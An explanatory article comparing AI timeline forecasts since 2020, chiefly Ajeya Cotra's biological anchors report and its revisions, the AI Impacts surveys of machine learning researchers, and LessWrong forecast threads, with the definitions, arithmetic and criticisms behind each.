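# AI Timeline Forecasts since 2020: AI Safety Analysts and Surveyed Machine Learning Researchers Compared

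## What was forecast, and who the two groups are

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the risks of advanced AI, gave even odds of "transformative AI" (TAI) by about 2050. Surveys of people who publish machine learning research gave dates about ten years later, though for a different milestone, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The 2016 survey gave 2061 and the 2022 survey gave 2060, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI safety analysts and surveyed researchers have both since moved their dates earlier. The questions are which group had less to correct, and whether a small correction is a sign of good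 forecasting.

The two forecasts are hard to compare because their dates refer to different events and because some of the people who run the surveys belong to the same community as Cotra.

### What a date leaves out

A timeline forecast spreads probability over many years. The median date is the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived, and it is usually the only part people quote. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Biological Anchors* gives the figures in Cotra's report as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, summarised the same report as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Shortening the forecast to "about 2050" leaves out the rest of this range, including a roughly one in five chance that the milestone does not arrive this century.

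Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give 2050 as their median year for a milestone. Anna gives a 10% chance that it arrives by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2100. Ben gives 10% by 2045 and 90% by 2055. Their forecasts differ, though a newspaper would report that they agree. A government deciding whether to prepare for arrival by 2030 would see a 10% chance in Anna's forecast and almost none in Ben's. If the milestone had not arrived by 2056, that would be stronger evidence against Ben's forecast than against Anna's.

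Forecasters worry that readers will make this mistake with real forecasts. When Cotra moved her median to 2040, Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The first commenter suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would conclude "we're ok until 2040".

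A second measure, years remaining, is the median date minus the year of the forecast. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by AI Impacts, reported its main result in this form, as 37 years to a 50% chance of HLMI. The two measures can change by different amounts because years remaining also depends on when the forecast was made. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest round of that survey series, gives a median of 2061 from the 2016 round and 2042 from the late 2024 round. The median date moved 19 years earlier, but years remaining fell by 27, from 45 to 18, because eight years passed between the rounds. If a forecaster says every year that the milestone is 30 years away, years remaining stays the same while the date moves a year later each time.

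### Four milestones

Cotra defined TAI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution had. Growth in world output rose about tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so Cotra roughly estimated by analogy that TAI has to be capable of raising growth to 20–30%. At 20% a year, an economy more than doubles in four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). When people quote the date without the definition, it is easy to miss how demanding this standard is.

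The definition refers to the growth rate that would follow if people used the software everywhere it would be profitable. A TAI date is therefore the date at which the software exists, so slow adoption would keep the growth out of the statistics but would not, strictly, postpone TAI. If growth did jump tenfold, economists could also disagree about how much of it to credit to software, as historians still disagree about how many separate factors drove the Industrial Revolution.

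Karnofsky used a looser definition, AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He focused on one route to that future, which he called PASTA, meaning systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is defined by what machines can do, so a claim about economic growth requires the further argument that faster research would increase growth.

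HLMI is also defined by capability. AI Impacts, the research project behind the surveys, says that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", in the wording given by Grace and colleagues. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as mathematics, and "more cheaply" rules out a laboratory demonstration at enormous cost.

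Full automation of labour (FAOL) applies nearly the same test to jobs. It arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be very close to it. Yet in 2023 the combined answers gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much. Different respondents answered the two questions. Those asked about FAOL first considered a list of particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and then tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. This may well have brought to mind jobs that are hard to automate. Because the two milestones nearly coincide by definition, the 69-year gap is a reason not to read either date too literally.

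The same name can also refer to different milestones. In a survey comparing the public's forecasts with those of AI researchers, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* used the same term for machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. This is easier to achieve than a milestone that covers every task, compares machines with people who do the job for a living, and includes a condition about cost.

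Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined of the four terms. It commonly means a system that matches people across most intellectual work, but forecasters differ on the details. A poll by the publication Cybernews, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported in October 2026, defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which many people would call AGI, from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The post gives a 50% chance that the second will follow the first within four years, and a 25% chance that the gap will be ten years or more. One writer's dates may therefore be a decade apart,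 depending on which definition a question uses.

HLMI is clearly harder to reach than AGI in the Cybernews sense, since it adds physical work, superiority to human workers and low cost. FAOL should be about as hard as HLMI, whatever the surveys found. TAI could come before or after HLMI. If Karnofsky's route is right, machines that automate research could set off explosive growth while people still do jobs such as wiring and nursing, and TAI would come first. But growth might depend on things that clever machines cannot speed up, such as building power stations or waiting for clinical trial results. Machines could then outperform people at every task for some years before they could raise growth to 20%.

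If TAI is easier to reach than HLMI, one person could consistently expect TAI in 2050 and HLMI in 2060, and the ten-year difference between the groups might reflect no disagreement. If TAI is harder, Cotra gave the earlier date to the harder target, and the real disagreement was wider than ten years. The surveys don't settle which view is right because they did not ask about TAI.

Later commentary has tended to blur the terms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, calls its headline forecast an "AGI timeline" centred on the 2050s and judges that this no longer looks plausible. That may be fair for AGI in the everyday sense, but it does not automatically apply to the milestone Cotra defined. A person can expect AI to do most office work by 2030 and still think that an economy capable of doubling in four years is two decades away.

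### Who made the forecasts

A safety-affiliated forecaster is someone who made a forecast for, or within, the community working on risks from advanced AI. Cotra is the central example. Her report grew out of discussions with two technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and she published it partly to inform thinking among effective altruists. It included a warning that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She released the draft on the forum LessWrong in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she asked "this community" for feedback and described her numbers as very much in flux.

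The AI safety analysts have no membership list and no agreed method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected Cotra's approach and expected AI sooner. Her report still strongly influenced the discussion. One reviewer of the draft called it the best thing anyone had written on timelines and argued that everyone should get their own dates by varying its model instead of averaging it with others. To the extent that people took this advice, their forecasts are not independent. An error in the model would affect all of them, so ten forecasts adapted from it are much weaker evidence than ten made from scratch.

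A surveyed ML researcher is someone who has published at a leading machine learning venue and answered a timeline survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) invited researchers who had published the previous year at five large conferences or in one journal, and 15% of those it reached responded. They know the technology first-hand, but they are, as Grace and colleagues put it, "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Most had no reason to work out a careful forecast before the questionnaire arrived, whereas Cotra spent more than a year on hers.

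People rarely join the safety community unless they already take advanced AI seriously, which probably favours early dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Portfolio, citing the survey team, reports that the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which respondents are drawn, so their staff are probably under-represented in the latest round. The surveys therefore mainly reflect the views of researchers who publish openly, and may miss many of those who build the largest systems.

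The two groups overlap. Safety researchers publish at the same conferences as other machine learning researchers and can be invited to the same surveys. AI Impacts releases the answers without names, so outsiders can't remove the safety researchers' answers and recompute the median. Amodei and Christiano were machine learning researchers when they advised on Cotra's project.

The overlap is greater still among the people who run the surveys. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, publishes research on AI risk as well as surveys, according to its web page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Stein-Perlman, who shared Cotra's revised date with the effective altruists, co-wrote the survey paper. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the study of the brain's computing power that Cotra's model draws on. AI Impacts thanks him for help with the 2023 survey, along with Dan Hendrycks and Ryan Greenblatt,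 who both work on AI safety. Academic machine learning is also involved, as a research group at Oxford lists the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), among its publications. People in the same circles had polled experts before. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, ran their survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on threats to humanity's survival. Their respondents' median estimate was a one-in-two chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050.

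The organisers choose the survey's questions and wording, but not the answers. Wording can change the results a lot, as the HLMI and FAOL questions show. However, the invitations went to authors on conference lists, most of whom had no tie to AI Impacts, and Grace and colleagues found that most kinds of researcher responded at similar rates. The organisers' own opinion is also an unlikely explanation for a survey that produces both 2047 and 2116. The unidentified safety researchers among the respondents are a separate problem for comparing the two groups. If they expect AI earlier than their colleagues do, they pull the survey median towards the safety community's dates and make the groups look more alike than they are.

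### Calibration, and why nobody can score the main forecasts

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. A weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about thirty of them.

No such record exists for TAI or HLMI, because there is no agreed arrival to count. Some people do say that AGI already exists, including 22.3% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll, according to Playtech. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* column from September 2026 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might open the AGI era. Both claims concern AGI, the most loosely defined of the four milestones.

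Each milestone can arrive only once, and even an undisputed arrival cannot show whether someone's 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time. If HLMI came in 2040, a forecaster who had given it a 30% chance by then would have done worse than one who had given it 60%, but neither would have been refuted. It is just as hard to draw conclusions when a milestone does not arrive. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so if that year ends without it, the outcome will be one to which the survey implicitly gave a 90% chance.

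## The 2020 biological anchors report and its 2022 revision

Cotra based her date on estimates of how much it would cost to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford to do so. Training means adjusting a neural network over a huge number of examples until it does a task well, and its cost depends largely on how much arithmetic this takes. That arithmetic is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations such as multiplications. Astral Codex Ten puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 10²³ FLOP.

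In a 2022 summary of the biological anchors report, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives several reasons for treating computation as the main constraint. Many of the algorithms behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had far more computing power. Larger training runs had also improved models fairly consistently. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, and researchers may find a cheaper one, so Epoch AI suggests that the date when the brute-force route becomes affordable could serve as a loose upper bound on when transformative AI arrives.

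### Six estimates from biology

Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and made six estimates, or "anchors", of the computation needed to produce something comparable.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. Cotra thought the raw figure was far too low, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and because the figure implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would produce TAI. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, was not transformative. Cotra settled on a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP.

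The evolution anchor is the total computation done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm. This gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP, ten trillion times the lifetime figure.

Three further anchors combine the brain's processing speed with what researchers know about training neural networks. As Karnofsky explains, Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks use their size less efficiently. She then estimated how many examples such a model would need and how long each example would last. Her term for this length is the effective horizon: roughly, how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word of a text, that takes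 about a second. For planning a research project it might take months. The calculation is:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

A "second of experience" is the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra used a short band of 1 to 1,000 seconds, a medium band of 1,000 to 1 million seconds (about 17 minutes to 12 days) and a long band of 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 12 days to 32 years).

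The genome anchor assumes a model with the brain's processing speed but only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It also assumes that each training example is very long, because feedback in evolution is slow.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Years for the requirement to halve | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 100 times |
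| Short horizon | 15% | 10³¹ | 3 | 100 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 | 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 1,000 times |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁸ | 2 | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 100,000 times |
| All anchors too low | 10% | none given | none given | none given |

The weights come from Epoch AI's summary, and the other figures come from a passage of Cotra's report that a commenter quoted under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Epoch AI gives somewhat different central values for the short horizon (10³²) and the long horizon (10³⁷), so even the exponents are approximate.

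The last row shows the 10% that Cotra reserved for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. She made no similar allowance for all of them being too high, though the lifetime anchor is already near the low end of what seemed possible in 2020.

The horizon was the most disputed part, and Cotra named it as her largest source of uncertainty. Karnofsky reports that some technical reviewers thought models would take little compute to train on the important tasks. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step, without a million attempts at whole essays. If scientific research breaks down in the same way, the short-horizon anchor deserves much more than 15% of the weight.

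### From computation to a date

Cotra used three trends to convert these amounts into dates. She estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and expected this to double every 2.5 years and level off after improving a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She drew on earlier megaprojects, such as the Manhattan Project, to set the ceiling.

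Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained image-recognition systems from several years and found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with halving times of two to three and a half years, because many researchers had worked directly on this narrow test, whereas nobody could work directly on a transformative model that did not yet exist. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, she also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and it turned out to be the one she got most wrong.

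The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. Its median leads to a date as follows:

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ | $300,000 trillion |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $590 trillion |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $1.2 trillion |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | 10²⁰ | $300 billion |

The FLOP requirement halves ten times between 2020 and 2040, falling about a thousandfold. Cotra allowed no further algorithmic progress for this anchor, so after 2040 only cheaper hardware lowers the cost. By 2045 the training run costs about $300 billion, or 1% of a $30 trillion economy, which is roughly the size of the US economy today. A developer that spent $300 million on a training run in 2025 could afford this one in 2045 if its budget doubled every two years. A larger starting budget would not bring the date forward much,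 because of the spending ceiling.

The same arithmetic gives about 2066 for the long-horizon median. The evolution median never becomes affordable at that ceiling, because the training run would still cost $10 trillion after all the improvements Cotra allowed.

Cotra's full calculation used a spread of FLOP requirements around each median. For every year, she worked out how much of each anchor's spread the largest budget could cover, multiplied that share by the anchor's weight, and added up the results:

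chance by year t = sum over the anchors of (weight × chance that the FLOP needed in year t is no more than the FLOP a developer can afford)

In the simplified example, half of the medium-horizon spread is affordable in 2045, so that anchor adds half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points, to the total for that year. The 10% reserve never adds to the total. The reserve and the unaffordable part of the evolution anchor account for much of the roughly one in five chance that TAI does not arrive by 2100.

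The model gave a 7.7% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 17.4% chance by 2036, so the chance of it arriving in a single year of that period averaged about 1.6%.

### Why people quote both 2050 and 2052

The model's median date for TAI is 2052. Epoch AI explains that Cotra gave her own median as 2050, a round number, to avoid suggesting more precision than the method can support. She put the probability of TAI by 2036 at about 15%, slightly below the model's figure. She chose that year to check Karnofsky's 2016 claim that TAI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

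The lower number is consistent with her view that the model overstated the chance of TAI in the near term and understated it in the long term. In the near term, unexpected obstacles such as regulation could delay TAI. In the long term, researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. The model also estimates only when someone could afford the training run. A developer would still have to hire people, run experiments and, as Karnofsky points out, find a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the relevant task.

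Cotra also published versions with more conservative and more aggressive inputs. According to *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, the conservative case had a median of 2090 and the aggressive case a median of 2040. The chance of TAI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative case and 45% in the aggressive one. Her best-guess median was 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040, the same as the aggressive case.

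### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra explained her move to a median of 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She now gave TAI about a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%) and 60% by 2050.

She worked out how strong the new evidence would have to be to justify raising the probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The odds rise from 0.15/0.85 to 0.35/0.65, or about threefold. What she had seen and worked out since 2020 would therefore have to be about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

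Cotra's main reason for the revision was a change in her view of what TAI would require. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it might be enough to automate most of the work of developing AI. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, for example, they would need only one year after building AI systems that made their field move ten times faster. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. Cotra still defined TAI by its effect on the world, but she had changed her mind about how AI could produce that effect, and little of that change came from watching AI systems improve.

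Her second reason was that she now thought a model could speed up AI research without being able to learn difficult new skills as efficiently as people do. She had given weight to long horizons partly because she thought a transformative model would need that ability and that training for it would be expensive. She had seen little evidence that such training was getting cheaper. Programming suits short-horizon training unusually well, since the internet holds vast amounts of code and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. A published biology paper, by contrast, leaves out most of the thinking behind the experiment.

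This made it more plausible that developers could reach TAI with roughly the computation needed to scale a language model up to the size of a brain. Cotra added this simpler possibility as a separate anchor. Her original short-horizon anchor had assumed examples averaging about 32 seconds, compared with about one second for a language model.

She also thought she had been wrong to assume that the trends in hardware, algorithms and spending would continue undisturbed. Profitable AI products would attract more investment in research, and AI systems might do some of that research. Both would make progress faster than the historical trend.

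Evidence from the previous two years contributed less to the revision. The 2020 model had assigned an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would eventually work. Those methods had kept improving when they might have stalled, so Cotra became modestly more confident that it would. AI had also done better on some standard tests than forecasters expected, though she was unsure how much that should change her forecast.

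The last change corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the correction equals about eight years of falling prices. It moves the median by less than that because spending also grows and algorithms improve over the same years.

Some evidence pointed toward longer timelines. Cotra was surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models. The Chinchilla research had also shown that developers make the best use of computation when they increase training data in proportion to a model's size. She had assumed that a model ten times larger needs only about 6.3 times as much data. Because she based the model's size on the brain, it stayed the same under the new rule, and the extra data increased the computation needed for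 training.

One reader objected that a better training recipe can't make TAI harder to reach, since developers could still use the old one. Another answered that Cotra's adjustment makes sense if the brain is close to the best possible design for its size, because a model of that size would then need the extra data to match it. This seems a lot to assume about the brain. If the goal is only to reach a given level of performance, a more efficient recipe is a reason to expect AI sooner. Overall, Cotra judged the reasons for later dates to be much weaker than the reasons for earlier ones.

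She disagreed with people who had short timelines on some points. She didn't expect AI systems to become general thinkers in one sudden jump, and she gave only about a 15% chance that TAI would cost less than $10 billion to train.

Readers questioned the shape of Cotra's new forecast, which implied that the probability of TAI would rise by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but by only 1 point a year during the 2040s. Cotra replied that the AI industry was in a spending boom that could not last. She argued that if tens of billions of dollars had not produced TAI by the 2040s, budgets would grow more slowly and so progress would slow. One critic agreed that there would be a slowdown but doubted that anyone could predict it would come so close to 2040.

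Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to revise too little. But most of her social circle believed in short timelines, and an early date made her career in AI risk look like a better choice. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have called them too early. She also admitted that she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been. If other safety-affiliated forecasters also hear criticism mostly from one side, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

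### Cotra's dates since 2022

By 2025 Cotra had revised her timelines again. In a forum comment, she said they were now close to those of safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with a median perhaps one or two years later. This implies a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032.

The milestone was easier than TAI, however. Greenblatt was forecasting AI that helps AI research as much as a tenfold increase in labour would, which a company could achieve internally while the world economy continued to grow at 3% a year. Cotra's probabilities look about five times higher than the 2020 model's, which were about 5% by 2028 and 9–11% by 2031–2032, but part of the increase comes from the easier target. How much depends on how quickly faster AI research would lead to TAI. One participant in the discussion said the harder milestone added only about two years to their own median.

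Cotra said she moved her date because AI systems had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected at computer tasks that take people a few hours, and the improvement seemed to be carrying over into practical use. Her revised date also partly reflects the views of Greenblatt and of engineers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. She said she now deferred heavily to them because they had more hands-on experience.

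Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts by then, and a 2.5% chance that AI would be able to sustain itself without people by then.

### Criticisms of the method

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with biology altogether. Aircraft don't fly the way birds do, and he saw no reason why the computation in a brain, let alone in all of evolution, should indicate how much an AI needs. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. Earlier forecasts of this kind give some support to his distrust. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing speed to predict artificial general intelligence by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

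A respondent in the 2025 discussion defended the comparison by arguing that similar reasoning works tolerably well in a few cases where people know the answer. If inventions tend to lag behind nature by a similar margin in different fields, the brain can give a rough idea of what an AI needs even if the AI works differently. He admitted that the evidence was thin, mainly one eight-page document, and wanted someone to test the pattern on more inventions and earlier decades. He still considered the method better than the alternatives, including asking people how far away AI felt.

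Astral Codex Ten finds Cotra and Yudkowsky each partly right. Up to 2026, progress had come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed, and the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods would not produce TAI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. On that view, TAI comes early either way, so his case for earlier dates did not depend on a new kind of AI.

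The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast assumes some background conditions, and that the model is still useful because it turns this assumption into a date. In the worked example, if hardware prices had stayed at their 2020 level, the medium-horizon run would cost $300 trillion even after every algorithmic improvement Cotra allowed, which is more than anyone could ever pay. The forecast therefore depends on hardware getting cheaper, although this doesn't settle whether the date is 2035 or 2065. Nostalgebraist's passing remark that Cotra had little support for her estimate of algorithmic progress proved to be the more useful criticism.

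Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra used a range of values for the computation TAI would need but single values for how fast its price fell and how fast algorithms improved. An error in either rate compounds over time. For example, if the medium-horizon requirement halved every 16 months instead of every two years, it would reach its minimum in about 2033 instead of 2040. Fixing the rates leaves this uncertainty out of the model's probabilities, which makes very early and very late dates look less likely than they should.

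Cotra provided the conservative and aggressive cases, and readers could change the inputs. But her headline probabilities came from the best-guess inputs. Astral Codex Ten notes that those probabilities gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

Some readers accepted the invitation to change the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replacing each number with his own estimate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the forecast must come from the forecaster's intuition, and the numbers merely follow it. Kokotajlo agreed that people, himself included, often fit models to their intuitions, but said that here playing with the model had changed his mind.

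Both have a point. An outsider can't use a model that can produce either date to decide which one to believe, but two people can use it to find out what they disagree about. Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed mainly about how much computation TAI would need. Kokotajlo's account is weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast published in 2020 would be, because he was recalling his views several years later, after events had made them look more plausible.

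Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy addressed a different omission, which Cotra had acknowledged in 2022. His 2023 model kept her method of estimating the computation TAI would need and added the effect of AI systems taking over parts of AI research. Adding this effect moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. The result supports Cotra's decision to revise her date, but it does not independently confirm her 2040 estimate, because she had already drawn on Davidson's research and his model uses her anchors.

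### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's past beliefs

In late 2025 Yudkowsky reopened the argument about the report by criticising Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned it. He claimed that the organisation had believed in a median timeline of about thirty years and a low risk of catastrophe, that these beliefs had controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He asked former insiders for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had controlled substantial amounts of money before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He would not accept staff's freedom to disagree as sufficient evidence against his claim.

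One respondent, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair description of the organisation's view around 2020, but denied that it had set out to promote that view. He recalled asking a member of staff for an opinion and getting no answer, because the organisation did not want the people it funded to adopt its beliefs. Cotra's behaviour partly fits this account. When she released her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to spread its conclusions widely, for example by posting the main charts on social media.

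Another respondent disputed the claim about funding. In 2016 Karnofsky had written that he would not have given AI risk such a high priority without at least a 10% chance of advanced AI within twenty years. Many staff thought money would do the most good if AI came early, because those were the cases they could still affect, so they made grants with early dates in mind. By this account, most of the AI safety budget funded work aimed at AI arriving before the organisation's median date.

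This is a good answer to the charge that the median forecast determined the grants, though it relies largely on the memories of people who were involved. It didn't satisfy Yudkowsky, who compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling passengers there is a 10% chance of serious flooding by next week. He thought that admitting a small chance of early disaster does little good if it persuades people they can wait. He also suspected that researchers had learned to say what their funder wanted to hear.

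One anonymous commenter described a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that a public statement would draw others into developing AI without convincing them of the danger. A single account can't show how common such secrecy was. If it was common, the forecasts published around 2020 were later than some members of the safety community privately believed, and the shift in published dates since then overstates the change in their beliefs.

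The respondents also disagreed about whether the 2050 forecast had failed. One commenter in a related discussion, whose own median was about 2045, argued that 2050 was still a reasonable median for TAI as Cotra had defined it, by its effect on economic growth. But events since 2020 count against parts of her reasoning, particularly the slow algorithmic progress she assumed, and she abandoned the 2050 forecast within two years.

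Another commenter compared Cotra with Yudkowsky, who in 2017 had made a half-serious bet at even odds that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. The commenter chose 2037 as a middle point between the dates he attributed to them, so Yudkowsky's date would prove closer than Cotra's if an AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy alone appeared by then. He put the chance of that at about 55%, which left Yudkowsky only slightly ahead. Yudkowsky objected that his main claim had been that nobody knew the date, and that he had called Cotra's date too late only because people pressed him to say in which direction she was wrong.

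## Polls and personal forecasts from the AI safety community

Cotra produced the AI safety community's most detailed timeline forecast of 2020. Other members gave both earlier and later median dates in 2020 and 2021, ranging from about 2030 to 2060, and many explained their reasoning publicly. These other forecasters were volunteers or single individuals, so their dates can't be taken as the opinion of the whole community.

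### The 2020 LessWrong thread

Shortly before Cotra released her draft, about 20 people posted their timelines for "human-level AGI" on LessWrong, in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020). Most used an online tool to divide their probability among periods of years, with a share for dates after 2100, which included never. The organisers combined the forecasts, giving more weight to those with more votes from readers:

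combined chance by year t = sum over forecasters of (share of votes × that forecaster's chance by year t)

The combined forecast reached 50% on 20 June 2047, three years before Cotra's median for transformative AI. Readers could vote for a forecast because they found it clear or because they agreed with it, so the weights measure popularity, which may have little to do with accuracy. The organisers also left "human-level AGI" undefined. One participant, Ethan Perez, used a definition from a forecasting website (roughly, a single model that can see, talk, act and reason), while another wrote about transformative AI.

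Perez gave a 25% chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling up and combining existing techniques. He multiplied the chances of three steps: a language model with human-level ability (3/4), adding vision (2/3) and adding the ability to act in the world (1/2). If this approach worked, he expected AGI between 2024 and 2037, with a median of 2029. Otherwise he thought AGI would need fundamental breakthroughs, and he spread that probability evenly over the rest of the century, leaving 15% for dates after 2100. The breakthrough route therefore adds about 0.75 percentage points a year, which puts his overall median around 2053.

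Another participant, Ben Pace, reached a similar date through different reasoning. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, he gave a 20% chance that current work would lead directly to AGI within 15 years, and a 55% chance that AGI would arrive between 2035 and 2070, after major bottlenecks and some projects the size of the Manhattan Project. If he spread that 55% evenly over those years, his median was about 2054.

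A third participant started from the age of the field. If AI research is T years old and nobody knows how far along it is, the chance that AGI is at least x more years away is T/(T + x). Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, T was 64 in 2020, which gives a 25% chance of AGI by about 2041 and a 50% chance by 2084. The participant combined this with a much earlier range, 2028 to 2045, for the case where existing methods are enough. One reader objected that the rule makes AGI more likely in the next few months than in any later period of the same length, even though it was clearly not months away. Another suggested measuring the field's age in years of researchers' work, which would give a much earlier date because most of that work was recent.

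The forecast with the earliest dates, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo's, had a median of October 2034 and gave roughly a one in three chance by 2026. He thought that if a hundred-thousandfold increase in computation was enough for transformative AI, it would probably arrive within about five years. A reader replied that such an increase might need enormous engineering projects, which tend to finish late. Kokotajlo thought this would matter only if AGI needed between a hundred thousand and ten million times more computation, because developers wouldn't need a giant project below that range and would have to wait for new ideas above it. He conceded that this middle case was about as likely as the fast one.

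He also gave only about a 30% chance that AGI would still come if it had not arrived by 2040, because progress in computing might have stalled by then. A year later his median had moved to 2030, even though he had lowered his probability for the years before 2025 after learning how hard it is to expand chip supply. This partly supports his later recollection that putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet produced a median of about 2030, but the median he posted in August 2020 was almost five years later than 2030.

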